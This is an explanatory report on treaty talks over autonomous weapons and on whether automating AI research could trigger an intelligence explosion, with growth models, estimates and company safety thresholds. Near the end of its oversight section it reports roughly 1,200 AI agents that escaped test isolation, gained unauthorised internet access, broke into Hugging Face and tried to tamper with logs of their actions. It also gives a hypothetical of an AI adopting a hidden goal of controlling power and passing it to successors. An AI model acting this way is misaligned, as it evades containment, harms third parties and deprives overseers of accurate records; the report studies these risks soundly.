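Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In early September 2026 the talks produced an agreement among 130 states, which Diemer (2026), in *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»*, called a first success. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons hoped the convention's review conference in November would lead to formal negotiations.

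On 21 November the UN arms conference gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an "instrument" on autonomous weapons. States will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia opposed a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Any member can block a decision because the convention works by consensus. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the meeting defended the outcome as a significant step after more than ten years of talks, while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a diluted mandate.

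JURIST describes 98 states as supporting a binding instrument on autonomous weapons or being open to negotiating one. That is a weaker commitment than the one in the Stop Killer Robots campaign's headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Those states could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as others did for landmines and cluster bombs, but it would not bind the United States or Russia unless they joined.

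### A ban, regulation or neither

About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a complete ban on fully autonomous weapons before the weapons spread. They argue that it is immoral to let a machine decide to kill a person, however accurate the machine is. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called such weapons "morally repugnant". Supporters of a ban also argue that cheap autonomous weapons would reach militias and criminals, and that a simple rule is harder to evade than a complicated one. But a total ban, if read literally, could cover the gun that saved USS Gravely.

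According to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), the ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects the operator can't predict and those designed to target people. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the types of target and the area, duration and scale of use. A Phalanx at sea would probably remain legal, but a drone sent to hunt for men with rifles would not. The ICRC points out that states banned blinding lasers before any army used them widely. That precedent is encouraging but may not apply to autonomous weapons, because armies could fight well without blinding lasers, and Ukraine's experience suggests that they would find autonomy much harder to give up.

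The United States prefers voluntary norms, and Russia contends that existing law is enough. The best argument for leaving the law unchanged, made in a 2018 American paper, is that automated targeting can strike more accurately and harm fewer civilians. A drone doesn't panic, and it can wait for a better view because it has no life to protect. But accuracy helps civilians only if commanders use it to protect them. The ICRC replies that the most technologically advanced recent wars have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation", and the reporting on Lavender describes an army using software to attack more people rather than to take more care over each one.

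Any treaty would also be hard to check. An inspector can recognise a blinding laser, but a drone that waits for a pilot's approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update can quickly turn one into the other. Limits on where autonomous weapons may be used, and against which targets, would be easier to enforce because investigators can examine what the weapons hit.

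## Why automating technology development is treated as pivotal

Research produces knowledge of how to make things, including better machines for doing research. A system that automated research would therefore make it possible to automate more work, in its own field and perhaps in many others. By contrast, a drone that hits its target more often does nothing to improve the next drone. A driverless taxi contributes slightly to its successors, because engineers train later software on its recordings, but the engineers still decide what to change.

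### Why growth depends on researchers

The economic argument starts with the diminishing returns from adding equipment. A farmer's first tractor transforms the farm, the second helps at harvest and the fifth goes unused. To keep getting richer, a country eventually needs better technology, which someone has to invent. Any number of people can use an idea at once, unlike a tractor, so one improved engine design can raise output on a million farms.

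In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) treat long-run growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. Across industries, products and firms, they found that research effort had risen substantially while research productivity had fallen sharply. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of computer chip density about every two years. Sustaining that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. With the workforce of the early 1970s, each doubling would now take about 36 years.

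The chip industry maintained its pace of progress by hiring more researchers. Rich countries as a whole have also added researchers faster than they have added people, by educating more of them and moving more into research. That can't continue indefinitely, because the share of people who do research will stop rising long before it reaches 100%. After that, the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population, which in many countries has stopped growing. If ideas keep getting harder to find, technological progress will then slow.

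If machines did research, research would no longer depend on the size of the population. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that if AI matched expert AI researchers and cost about as much to run as today's AI, one leading company's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. They add that, at the current pace of efficiency improvements, this automated workforce could grow 100-fold in months or years, whereas the number of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

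### Machines as researchers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this argument to a wider audience in 2021 in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*. It describes a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA, which could do everything people now do to speed up science and technology. Karnofsky reasons that computers already help with innovation, but people still do an essential part of the work, and their numbers grow slowly. PASTA systems could copy themselves, run at different speeds and find cheaper ways to make more PASTA systems, so more ideas would lead to more researchers, who would have more ideas.

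Karnofsky thinks that AI systems merely as good as people at making more such systems could cause explosive progress. The work could be divided among many AIs instead of being done by a single mind. He imagines some AIs writing papers, others judging whether the papers are original or contain errors, and "manager" AIs allocating the work. This resembles Drexler's collection of services.

The word "everything" makes Karnofsky's definition demanding. If AI did all of a research project except one step, the speed at which people did that step would still limit the project's pace.

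In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) analyse how much automating research matters. They treat research as a set of tasks that are all needed, so doing one very well can't make up for neglecting another. Their results depend on how automation proceeds.

| Research tasks that machines take over | What happens to growth in the long run |
| --- | --- |
| A fixed share, once | It returns to its old rate, though from a higher level of technology |
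| A constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year | It settles at a higher rate |
| All of them | It keeps accelerating, unless ideas get harder to find too quickly |

Partial automation helps because it frees people for the tasks that remain. Suppose 100 researchers each do one of 100 tasks, and machines take over 5% of the remaining tasks every year. After 14 years about 49 tasks are left, so the number of researchers on each has doubled to about two without any hiring.

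For this steady automation, Aghion and colleagues derive a growth rate for ideas of (*a* + *n*) / (1 − φ), where *n* is the growth rate of the number of researchers, *a* is the growth that automation adds to their effectiveness, and φ describes how much past ideas help in finding new ones. If φ is 0.5 and the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, ideas grow by 2% a year without automation. If automation also adds 2% a year to researchers' effectiveness, ideas grow by 6% a year.

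The three economists also explain why full automation might disappoint. An AI might absorb more existing knowledge than any person can, which would help if research is limited by how much people can learn. But if the easy discoveries have already been made, AI may improve researchers only as one might improve fishermen, and "it would not change what is in the pond". Physical limits matter too. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, yet economic growth hasn't accelerated. Power stations have improved only modestly, and the laws of thermodynamics leave little room for more.

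### From better AI to other technology

The loop would probably start in software, where a company can use a better model on the next research problem almost immediately. Better software can then help design chips by proposing circuit layouts and testing them in simulation, but somebody has to manufacture each new design, and building a chip factory takes years.

Robots could reduce some of that delay. AI can write and train the software that controls a robot, and capable robots could help build factories and handle samples in laboratories. But robots are still limited by how fast physical processes happen, and their designers have to build and break real machines to find out what fails.

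In laboratory science, general-purpose and specialised AI already do different parts of the work. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) studied 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini models and an inventory of over 2,600 specialised scientific models. Scientists used the general-purpose models for analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts, and the specialised ones for discipline-specific predictions and data. An AI system called Aardvark Weather replaced the entire conventional process of numerical weather prediction, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Stanford HAI finds the clearest breakthroughs in fields with good existing data, such as structural biology and materials science.

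Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) draws on 207,000 research sessions to explore how far AI could automate research. According to a Chinese news report on the results, 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), current AI, if fully used, could take over 27–52% of the researcher hours in a new study, with a median of 38%. A scientist who spent that 38% on more of the same work would produce about 61% more. Automating the whole process could raise output 16-fold. These figures are scenarios rather than measurements of discoveries, and they come from a company that sells the AI.

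### Research fields that speed one another up

Advances in other fields may keep a field's progress accelerating when it would otherwise fade. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an "innovation network", in which research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive.

The model has two kinds of feedback. Technological feedback runs between research fields, for example when better software helps engineers design chips and better chips allow more software research. Economic feedback occurs when higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning its rate keeps rising, if the two together are strong enough to overcome the diminishing returns to new ideas.

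To see why the links between software and chips matter, suppose a 10% improvement in software allows enough extra research to improve software by another 6% and chips by 5%. Suppose also that a 10% improvement in chips leads to a further 6% improvement in chips and 5% in software.

| Round of research | Software gain without the link to chips | Software gain with the link | Chip gain with the link |
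| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 6% | 6% | 5% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 6.1% | 6.0% |
| 4 | 2.2% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

Each software gain would be smaller than the last without the link, but with it the gains soon start to grow by about 10% a round. Neither field could sustain this growth by itself. If the links were weaker, say 3% instead of 5%, the gains would shrink in both fields.

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to recent AI progress. When they assumed that software research was fully automated but only 5% of research tasks in other sectors were, the simulation reached a singularity, the point where modelled growth becomes infinite, within six years. This is best read as a warning that very fast growth could arrive within years if the assumptions hold.

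They find that bottlenecks don't change this conclusion if machines take over new tasks fast enough. The finding depends heavily on that condition. Chan and colleagues, who include two of the four economists behind the simulation, acknowledge that nobody has good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks will slow everything else down.

### Would automating ordinary work matter more?

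In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Epoch AI, 2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that people who expect research to drive AI's economic effects have misjudged where growth comes from. By their figures, US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Private research spending contributed 0.2 percentage points of this, and public research roughly doubled that to 0.4 points, or about a fifth of the total. Giving workers more equipment contributed around half. The rest came from sources such as better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

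Employers also spend about 20 times as much on ordinary labour as on research labour. Erdil and Barnett conclude that AI would add more value by doing everyone's jobs than by doing researchers' jobs, although they accept that automating research alone could add at least a few percentage points to annual growth.

The economists Trammell and Korinek partly support this view. In their review of growth models, fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even if humans still did the research, because machines could build more machines. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone.

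The one-fifth figure probably understates how much research matters in the long run. Firms bought so much equipment partly because it kept improving, and few would have kept buying 1988 computers for 34 years. If new technology led to most of the spending on equipment, some of the half attributed to equipment should be attributed to research as well. Erdil and Barnett reply that even if one generously assumes that research explains all productivity gains beyond those from extra labour and equipment, 10% more research would raise output by about 3%, compared with 6% for 10% more labour.

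They also argue that people would see waves of automation across the economy before any explosion in science. They went through 14 tasks that make up a medical scientist's job and judged that only six could be done with abstract reasoning alone. The others included handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. They argue that by the time AI could do all of these tasks, it could already do most ordinary jobs.

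That is convincing for medicine but less so for AI research, which takes place almost entirely on computers. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, gives several reasons why AI research could be automated early. AI researchers are expensive to employ, few regulations protect their jobs, and AI companies know the work well and have records of it to train on. Failures also matter less in research than in surgery, since one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones.

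Events up to late 2026 fit the reply better than Erdil and Barnett's forecast. AI now writes most of the code inside leading AI companies, while most other firms still report that it has had no effect on employment. Erdil and Barnett could fairly answer that writing code is only part of research and that their forecast was about full automation. They also doubt that AI research could accelerate for long without far more computing hardware.

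The two sides are partly answering different questions. An automated accountant and an automated weapons designer might add equally to national income, but a government worried about its rivals would not consider them equally important. The forum reply makes this point about AI, chip design, cyberattack and military technology, where a narrow lead in research could matter more than a large rise in consumption.

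### Laboratories, factories and regulators

Suppose a biology project takes ten months, of which the scientists spend four reading, planning and analysing, and six waiting for cells to grow. An AI that did the scientists' work instantly would cut the project to six months, making it about 1.7 times as fast. Even a much more intelligent AI could not shorten it further unless it found a way to grow the cells faster or do without them.

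A survey by Codreanu and colleagues suggests that science is already running into this problem. The 637 American and British scientists surveyed reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. Nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, as Gamble notes in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026). The scientists also wanted more help checking AI's output. Codreanu told Gamble that the tasks AI may still do poorly continue to hold back discovery.

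The seven hours that scientists estimate they save are a modest gain. If work that took 47 hours now takes 40, a scientist gets about 18% more done. A longer backlog could mean that AI is producing good ideas faster than laboratories can test them, or that it is producing many plausible but bad ones. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that AI has helped less at the laboratory bench. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) says the biggest question for policymakers and science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas.

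Nonetheless, 98% of the scientists surveyed in *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field. The study, from OpenAI, covers scientists who had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so it probably includes few sceptics. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average participant's scientific messages, and speeding up these parts of science does the least to shorten an experiment.

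AI could weaken some of these limits. It might choose experiments better, so that fewer are needed, or replace some with simulations. Robots could run many experiments at once. But a drug trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes five years, regardless of the number of researchers. Manufacturers then need materials and factories, and regulators need evidence. Chan and colleagues accept that, for these reasons, even AI that is better than people at almost everything might not speed up technology much.

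The delays mainly affect the last part of the feedback claim, that faster AI progress would spread to technology in general. AI research has limits, particularly in computing power, but it doesn't have to wait for drug regulators or slow biological processes. AI could therefore improve very quickly for a time while medicine and manufacturing changed at closer to their usual speed.

### Less time, weaker oversight and a bigger lead

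Such uneven acceleration could be more dangerous than general acceleration. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus copies itself and spreads, while people have to manufacture vaccines and inject them one patient at a time. Defence might keep pace better in computer security, where both attack and repair consist largely of software. Even there, governments and companies would have less time to notice a problem and agree on a response.

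Automation could also leave people less able to understand the AI they are responsible for. If researchers stop doing the work, they lose chances to spot mistakes and eventually the expertise to recognise them. Karnofsky gives the example of an AI rewarded for advancing technology, which might learn that it usually succeeds when it controls more electricity and start pursuing electricity for its own sake. The two aims would look the same in training until the AI was powerful enough to act on the difference. An AI with the wrong aims could pass them on to a successor it helped to train.

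There is now a real example of the second half of this worry. In 2026, roughly 1,200 AI agents inside OpenAI were supposed to complete computer security tests in isolation. Chan and colleagues recount that the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. The incident shows that a large group of AI agents can get past the arrangements meant to contain them, though it wasn't an intelligence explosion.

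Faster progress would also make small leads more valuable. If one company or country stayed four months behind another while both moved ten times as fast as today, that gap would equal more than three years of progress at today's rate. A state might use such a lead to gain a decisive advantage in cyberattack, and a rival that foresaw this might threaten to strike first. Within a country, the need for other people's cooperation has often restrained would-be dictators, but leaders who could automate the work of soldiers and officials would depend on it less.

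There are reasons to expect a milder outcome. AI may surpass people in mathematics and computer security long before it does in everything else, which would give society some warning. Automated researchers could work on safety as well as capability. Competitors might also copy advances quickly enough that no one gets far ahead, although more groups would then have powerful AI.

### Drawing a line in advance

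Some AI companies treat automated AI research as a danger threshold in their safety frameworks, which are voluntary policies that link AI capabilities to precautions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lists AI self-improvement alongside biological and chemical weapons and cyberattack. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of this would be that, for several months, a whole generation's worth of model improvement took a fifth of the time it took in 2024. At the Critical level, OpenAI would have to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

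Anthropic's policy in 2025 set a first threshold at AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and a higher one at AI that could dramatically accelerate progress. Google DeepMind's framework that year had one threshold for substantially accelerating AI development and another for automating the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at comparable cost.

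A threshold based on observed speed gives late warning. If progress ran at five times its old pace and OpenAI took three months to confirm it, the company would by then have made what used to be 15 months' worth of progress. Thresholds based on what a model can do give earlier warning, but someone has to judge whether a model that succeeds in tests would also succeed in research.

Outside supervision is also difficult because companies often use new models for research before releasing them, as Toner and colleagues found. A rule that applied only at public release could come too late. In September 2026 Chan and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what companies must measure. They propose that governments consider requiring standard reports on how much research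 AI does and how fast AI is improving. Independent assessors could test models before companies use them internally, and governments could prepare ways to pause particular research in data centres or limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period.

They suggest the strictest reporting and auditing for companies at the frontier of automated AI research, or above some capability threshold, but don't say where the threshold should be. They also warn that a government with the power to slow research could abuse it by slowing every company except one it favours.

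Toner and colleagues report that experts at their 2025 workshop did not agree on what the early signs of an explosion look like, which makes the threshold harder to set. The participants held different assumptions about how AI research works, so the same new data could lead one expert to expect acceleration and another to expect a plateau.

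## When the feedback loop speeds up and when it fades

If AI did all of AI research, better software would let the same computers do more research, but each further improvement would take more research than the last. Progress would speed up if the first effect were stronger and fade if the second were.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson weighed these effects in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. They concluded that AI software has probably been improving faster than the research effort behind it has grown, so a fully automated loop would accelerate.

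Forethought illustrates the reasoning with AIs that write research papers. At first a company's computers can run one AI, which writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the AI's efficiency. After two months the same computers can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months. If the one after that takes 18, the four AIs then running need four and a half months. Progress fades because each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the AIs together write papers faster. But if the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half, the time per doubling shrinks to six weeks and then to about five.

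The workforce doubles whenever efficiency doubles, so progress speeds up as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before.

### The standard model

Economists express the same idea as an equation, which Chan and colleagues apply to AI research:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here *A* is the quality of AI software, measured for instance by how little compute a given task needs, and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. *E* is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling their number makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work.

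The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by *A* gives the growth rate of software quality, A^(−β) · E^λ. If the number of researchers is fixed and β is 1, the growth rate halves every time software quality doubles.

With full automation, doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same computers can run, so *E* is proportional to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *E*, and leaving out a constant, gives:

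growth rate of A = A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves. Researchers usually write this condition as a ratio, *r* = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. Roughly, *r* is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. (Ord uses the letter *r* for 1 + λ − β instead. The two numbers can differ, but they are always on the same side of 1.)

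When *r* is below 1, each doubling of software quality takes longer than the last and progress fades. When *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time and progress accelerates. When *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. This seems unlikely to happen by chance, but Forethought suggests that people might produce it by slowing AI research whenever it seemed too fast and relaxing the limits when it seemed too slow, much as many countries tightened and eased Covid lockdowns.

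### A tenfold speed-up in 17 months

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes *r* about 1.39. The difference between the two exponents is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first takes 4.5 months, which is how long better software has recently taken to double the efficiency of training.

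It takes about 8.5 doublings for the pace to rise tenfold. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine, which take about 17 months. At that point, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

Lowering λ to 0.81 and leaving β alone makes *r* 0.8, and each doubling then takes 15% longer than the last.

| Doubling of software quality | Months if r = 0.8 | Months if r = 1 | Months if r = 1.39 |
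| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second | 5.2 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Third | 5.9 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| Fifth | 7.8 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Ninth | 13.6 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| All nine together | 75 | 40.5 | 17 |

Nine doublings make software 512 times better in every column. Even when progress fades, the nine doublings take a little over six years, though by then the pace has dropped to 29% of its starting level.

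The 17-month figure depends heavily on the inputs. A λ of 1.40 is odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, whereas economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. If both exponents were half as large, *r* would still be 1.39, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months. *r* determines whether progress speeds up, and the difference between λ and β determines how sharply. The starting pace matters just as much. The fall in the compute needed to match GPT-2 implies that efficiency doubles about every nine months instead of every 4.5, which would double all the times in the table.

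If the doublings in the last column continued for ever, they would take less than 19 months in total, after which software would be infinitely good according to the equation. Chan and colleagues accept that this can't happen and that *r* must eventually fall below 1, because computers have physical limits. Ord compares the equation to an exponential curve fitted to the early part of a process that later levels off. The equation can describe a long stretch of progress well but be wrong about how it ends.

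Ord also shows that the leap to infinity results partly from the equation's form. If the speed of progress were proportional to A · log(A), growth would eventually overtake any exponential but would never become infinite in finite time. The standard equation can't produce this kind of growth, and it also leaves out the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes.

### Estimating r from history

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI takes over the research, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. If software efficiency doubled three times while research effort doubled twice, *r* is 1.5.

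Chan and colleagues take their exponents from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of *r* lie between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. The 90% intervals are wide: 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1. Forethought lists central estimates for other kinds of software, including 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Its best guess for AI was between 1 and 4.

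Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the authors who had published in each subfield. This misses people in neighbouring fields whose ideas spread. For example, residual connections, which make very deep neural networks easier to train, came to language models from computer vision. But counting more fields would include people who contributed nothing. The choice of fields wouldn't affect the estimate of *r* if research effort grew equally fast in all of them. The estimate would be too low if effort in the uncounted fields grew more slowly, and too high if it grew faster.

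The growth of computing power is a more serious problem, because it coincided with the software progress. Some ideas work well only on big computers. The transformer, the network design behind most large language models, brings large gains when training compute is high and fairly small ones when it is low. Suppose efficiency doubled three times while research effort doubled twice, but one of the three efficiency doublings happened only because computers had become more powerful. With compute held fixed, *r* would be 1 instead of 1.5, and the loop would no longer accelerate.

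Other omissions push the estimate the other way. Most studies leave out progress in post-training and in the tools that surround a model, so they may underestimate how much software has improved.

Even a perfect historical estimate might not apply to automated research. Economists have tested this kind of model mostly on growth of a few per cent a year. An automated workforce could grow far faster, and some problems have to be solved one after another, however many researchers are available.

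### How big and how fast

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts with an estimate for computer vision and adjusts it for the conditions of an automated loop.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training brings further gains | 4 |
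| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't look for ideas that need larger computers | 1.7 |
| The easiest improvements are used up before full automation | 1.2 |

The final range is 0.4 to 3.6, and Forethought puts the chance that progress would at first accelerate at about 60%. That figure depends heavily on judgement. The second row doubles *r* because small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity suggest that a more capable AI is worth several less capable ones. Without that doubling, the calculation would give 0.6, and progress would fade.

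Forethought also estimates how much faster progress would become with full automation. It imagines a company replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. This is 900 times as much labour, but Forethought expects software progress to become only about eight times faster, with a range of 2 to 32, because parallel researchers duplicate work and still need compute for experiments. One source for the estimate is a survey of five AI researchers, whose guesses for the speed-up in overall AI progress ranged from 2-fold to 20-fold.

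The last input is how much software could improve before reaching its limits. Forethought estimates that training the first fully automated system would take roughly 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. Human learning could itself be more efficient, since people live too briefly to learn everything their brains could hold and spend much of their time on other things. Forethought concludes that training could become between a million and ten quadrillion (10^16) times more efficient, but calls this parameter a massive uncertainty.

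Thousands of simulations over these ranges gave the following results.

| Amount of AI progress, at recent rates | Chance that it fits into one year | Chance that it fits into four months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

The simulations hold compute constant. Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute, so matching three years of overall progress through software alone requires six years' worth of software improvements.

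Most of the compression in a typical case comes from the initial jump. If software progress became eight times faster and stayed at that pace, a year would bring four years' worth of AI progress. The feedback is weak by comparison. With Forethought's middle values, each doubling at first takes 97% as long as the one before, compared with 76% in Chan and colleagues' example. Anyone who doubts the eightfold jump therefore has reason to doubt the 60% too, whatever they think about *r*.

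Progress can also be fast while the loop is fading. In Forethought's earlier paper, *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling after automation takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times better in under a year. Forethought considers this roughly comparable to the recent yearly improvement in leading AI systems, including improvement from more hardware.

### Loops that still include people

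The condition that *r* exceeds 1 assumes full automation. Cunningham and colleagues derive a more general condition from elasticities, each of which is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%.

In the basic model, algorithmic efficiency affects the speed of further improvement in two ways. The direct effect is that past discoveries make the next ones harder or easier. The indirect effect is that more efficient algorithms produce a more capable AI, which then helps find better algorithms. The strength of the indirect effect is the product of the elasticities at each step. Progress accelerates by itself if the direct and indirect effects add up to more than 1.

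Suppose the direct effect is 0.2, a 1% gain in efficiency makes AI 2% more capable, and each 1% gain in capability makes research 0.3% faster. The indirect effect is then 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 and the total is 0.8, so progress fades. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and the 0.3% rises to 0.45%, the total rises to 1.1 and progress accelerates, even though people could still be doing much of the research. Under full automation, using Chan and colleagues' numbers, the direct effect is −0.01 and the indirect effect is 1.40, for a total of 1.39.

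The elasticities can change over time, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts". Suppose training a model takes two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that step's compute to a tenth reduces the total by 45%. Eliminating the step's compute entirely would save only another 5 percentage points. Progress would surge and then stall until AI learned to improve the other step. Improvements that a computer can check with little compute, such as making a finished model run faster, will probably come before improvements to a model's basic design, which take a lot of compute to test.

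Burtsev (2026) independently derives a similar threshold in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. Burtsev calculates a "reproduction number" for improvements, like the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. This number is the boost that an improvement gives to later research, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. If it is above 1, small improvements build on each other from one generation of AI to the next.

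The speed of AI progress is a poor test of whether the loop sustains itself. A company that spends heavily on researchers and computers can progress quickly even if the loop's reproduction number is well below 1, while a loop with a number just above 1 may speed up too slowly for anyone to notice.

An industry can also cross the threshold when no single company in it has. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own improvements, and each gains another 0.5 from the other's improvements through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. Together they have a reproduction number of 1.2, which an outside auditor who examined only one company would miss.

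### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" AI capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Their condition for accelerating algorithmic progress includes only narrow capabilities, because the loop doesn't require AI to get better at anything other than AI research.

Broad capabilities also accelerate only if gains in algorithmic efficiency keep carrying over to them. Suppose the direct and indirect effects of efficiency add up to 1.2, enough for algorithms to accelerate. If each 1% gain in efficiency also weakens the link to broad capabilities by 0.3%, the total for broad capabilities is 0.9, too low for them to accelerate. This could happen if AI learned to optimise algorithms by running a huge number of tests on a computer but had no comparable source of data about running a warehouse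 or treating patients.

Cunningham and colleagues call the sharp division a strong simplification. A narrow acceleration would probably also reach mathematics and much of programming, where computers can check the answers, and might later spread further.

### Cheaper researchers and better ones

The standard model counts researchers but doesn't directly account for how good they are. Ord therefore says it describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. Forethought gets around this by counting any gain in capability as a doubling if it speeds up research as much as twice as many AIs would.

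That conversion fails if some research is beyond weaker researchers altogether. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The standard model implies that a large enough crowd of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe.

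Tadepalli's model separates gains in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from gains in efficiency, the amount of research a given amount of compute produces on those tasks. Gains in one can't make up for a lack of gains in the other for long. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough compute to run the equivalent of 500 more. If its AI learned to do every research task but needed as much compute as before, the company would have the equivalent of 1,500 researchers and no way to get more. If instead its AI needed almost no compute but could do only 80% of the work, people would have to do the other 20%. Even if they all concentrated on that part, research would go at most five times as fast as before, assuming every task was necessary.

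Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires *r* to exceed 1 for both kinds of gain. Tadepalli estimates *r* for efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The estimate is based on data showing that, each year, AI became about 2.51 times as efficient while research staff at leading companies grew about 2.36-fold. If efficiency had grown 2.2-fold a year instead, it would have been 0.92.

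Tadepalli measures capability using METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's tasks, each doubling of the time horizon would let AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After removing the part of the trend due to growing compute, Tadepalli gets a central value of 3.45 and an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The calculation assumes that the time a task takes a person is a good guide to whether AI can do it, which is doubtful for work such as choosing a research direction.

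Both numbers exceeded 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. In another 37%, AI quickly became capable enough but did not become efficient enough. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because that figure depends on the ranges chosen for uncertain inputs, and the model leaves out limits on the compute available for training and experiments.

The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. Better data on how fast frontier models are becoming cheaper to run would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the loop accelerates, more than knowing all the other inputs combined. AI companies have that data, but published estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten.

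## What could slow the loop

The standard model of the feedback loop leaves out the time AI researchers would spend waiting for free computers, training runs and one another's results. Any of these waits could hold up progress, however many researchers a company had.

### Compute for experiments

A company that automated its research would gain many automated researchers but no extra chips, so each researcher would have less computing power for testing ideas. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to rapid acceleration.

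How much limited compute would slow the loop depends on whether research labour and compute are substitutes or complements. They are substitutes if extra researchers can make up for a lack of experiments, for instance by choosing them more carefully, and complements if the extra researchers would mostly be waiting for compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements; at zero, extra labour is useless without extra compute.

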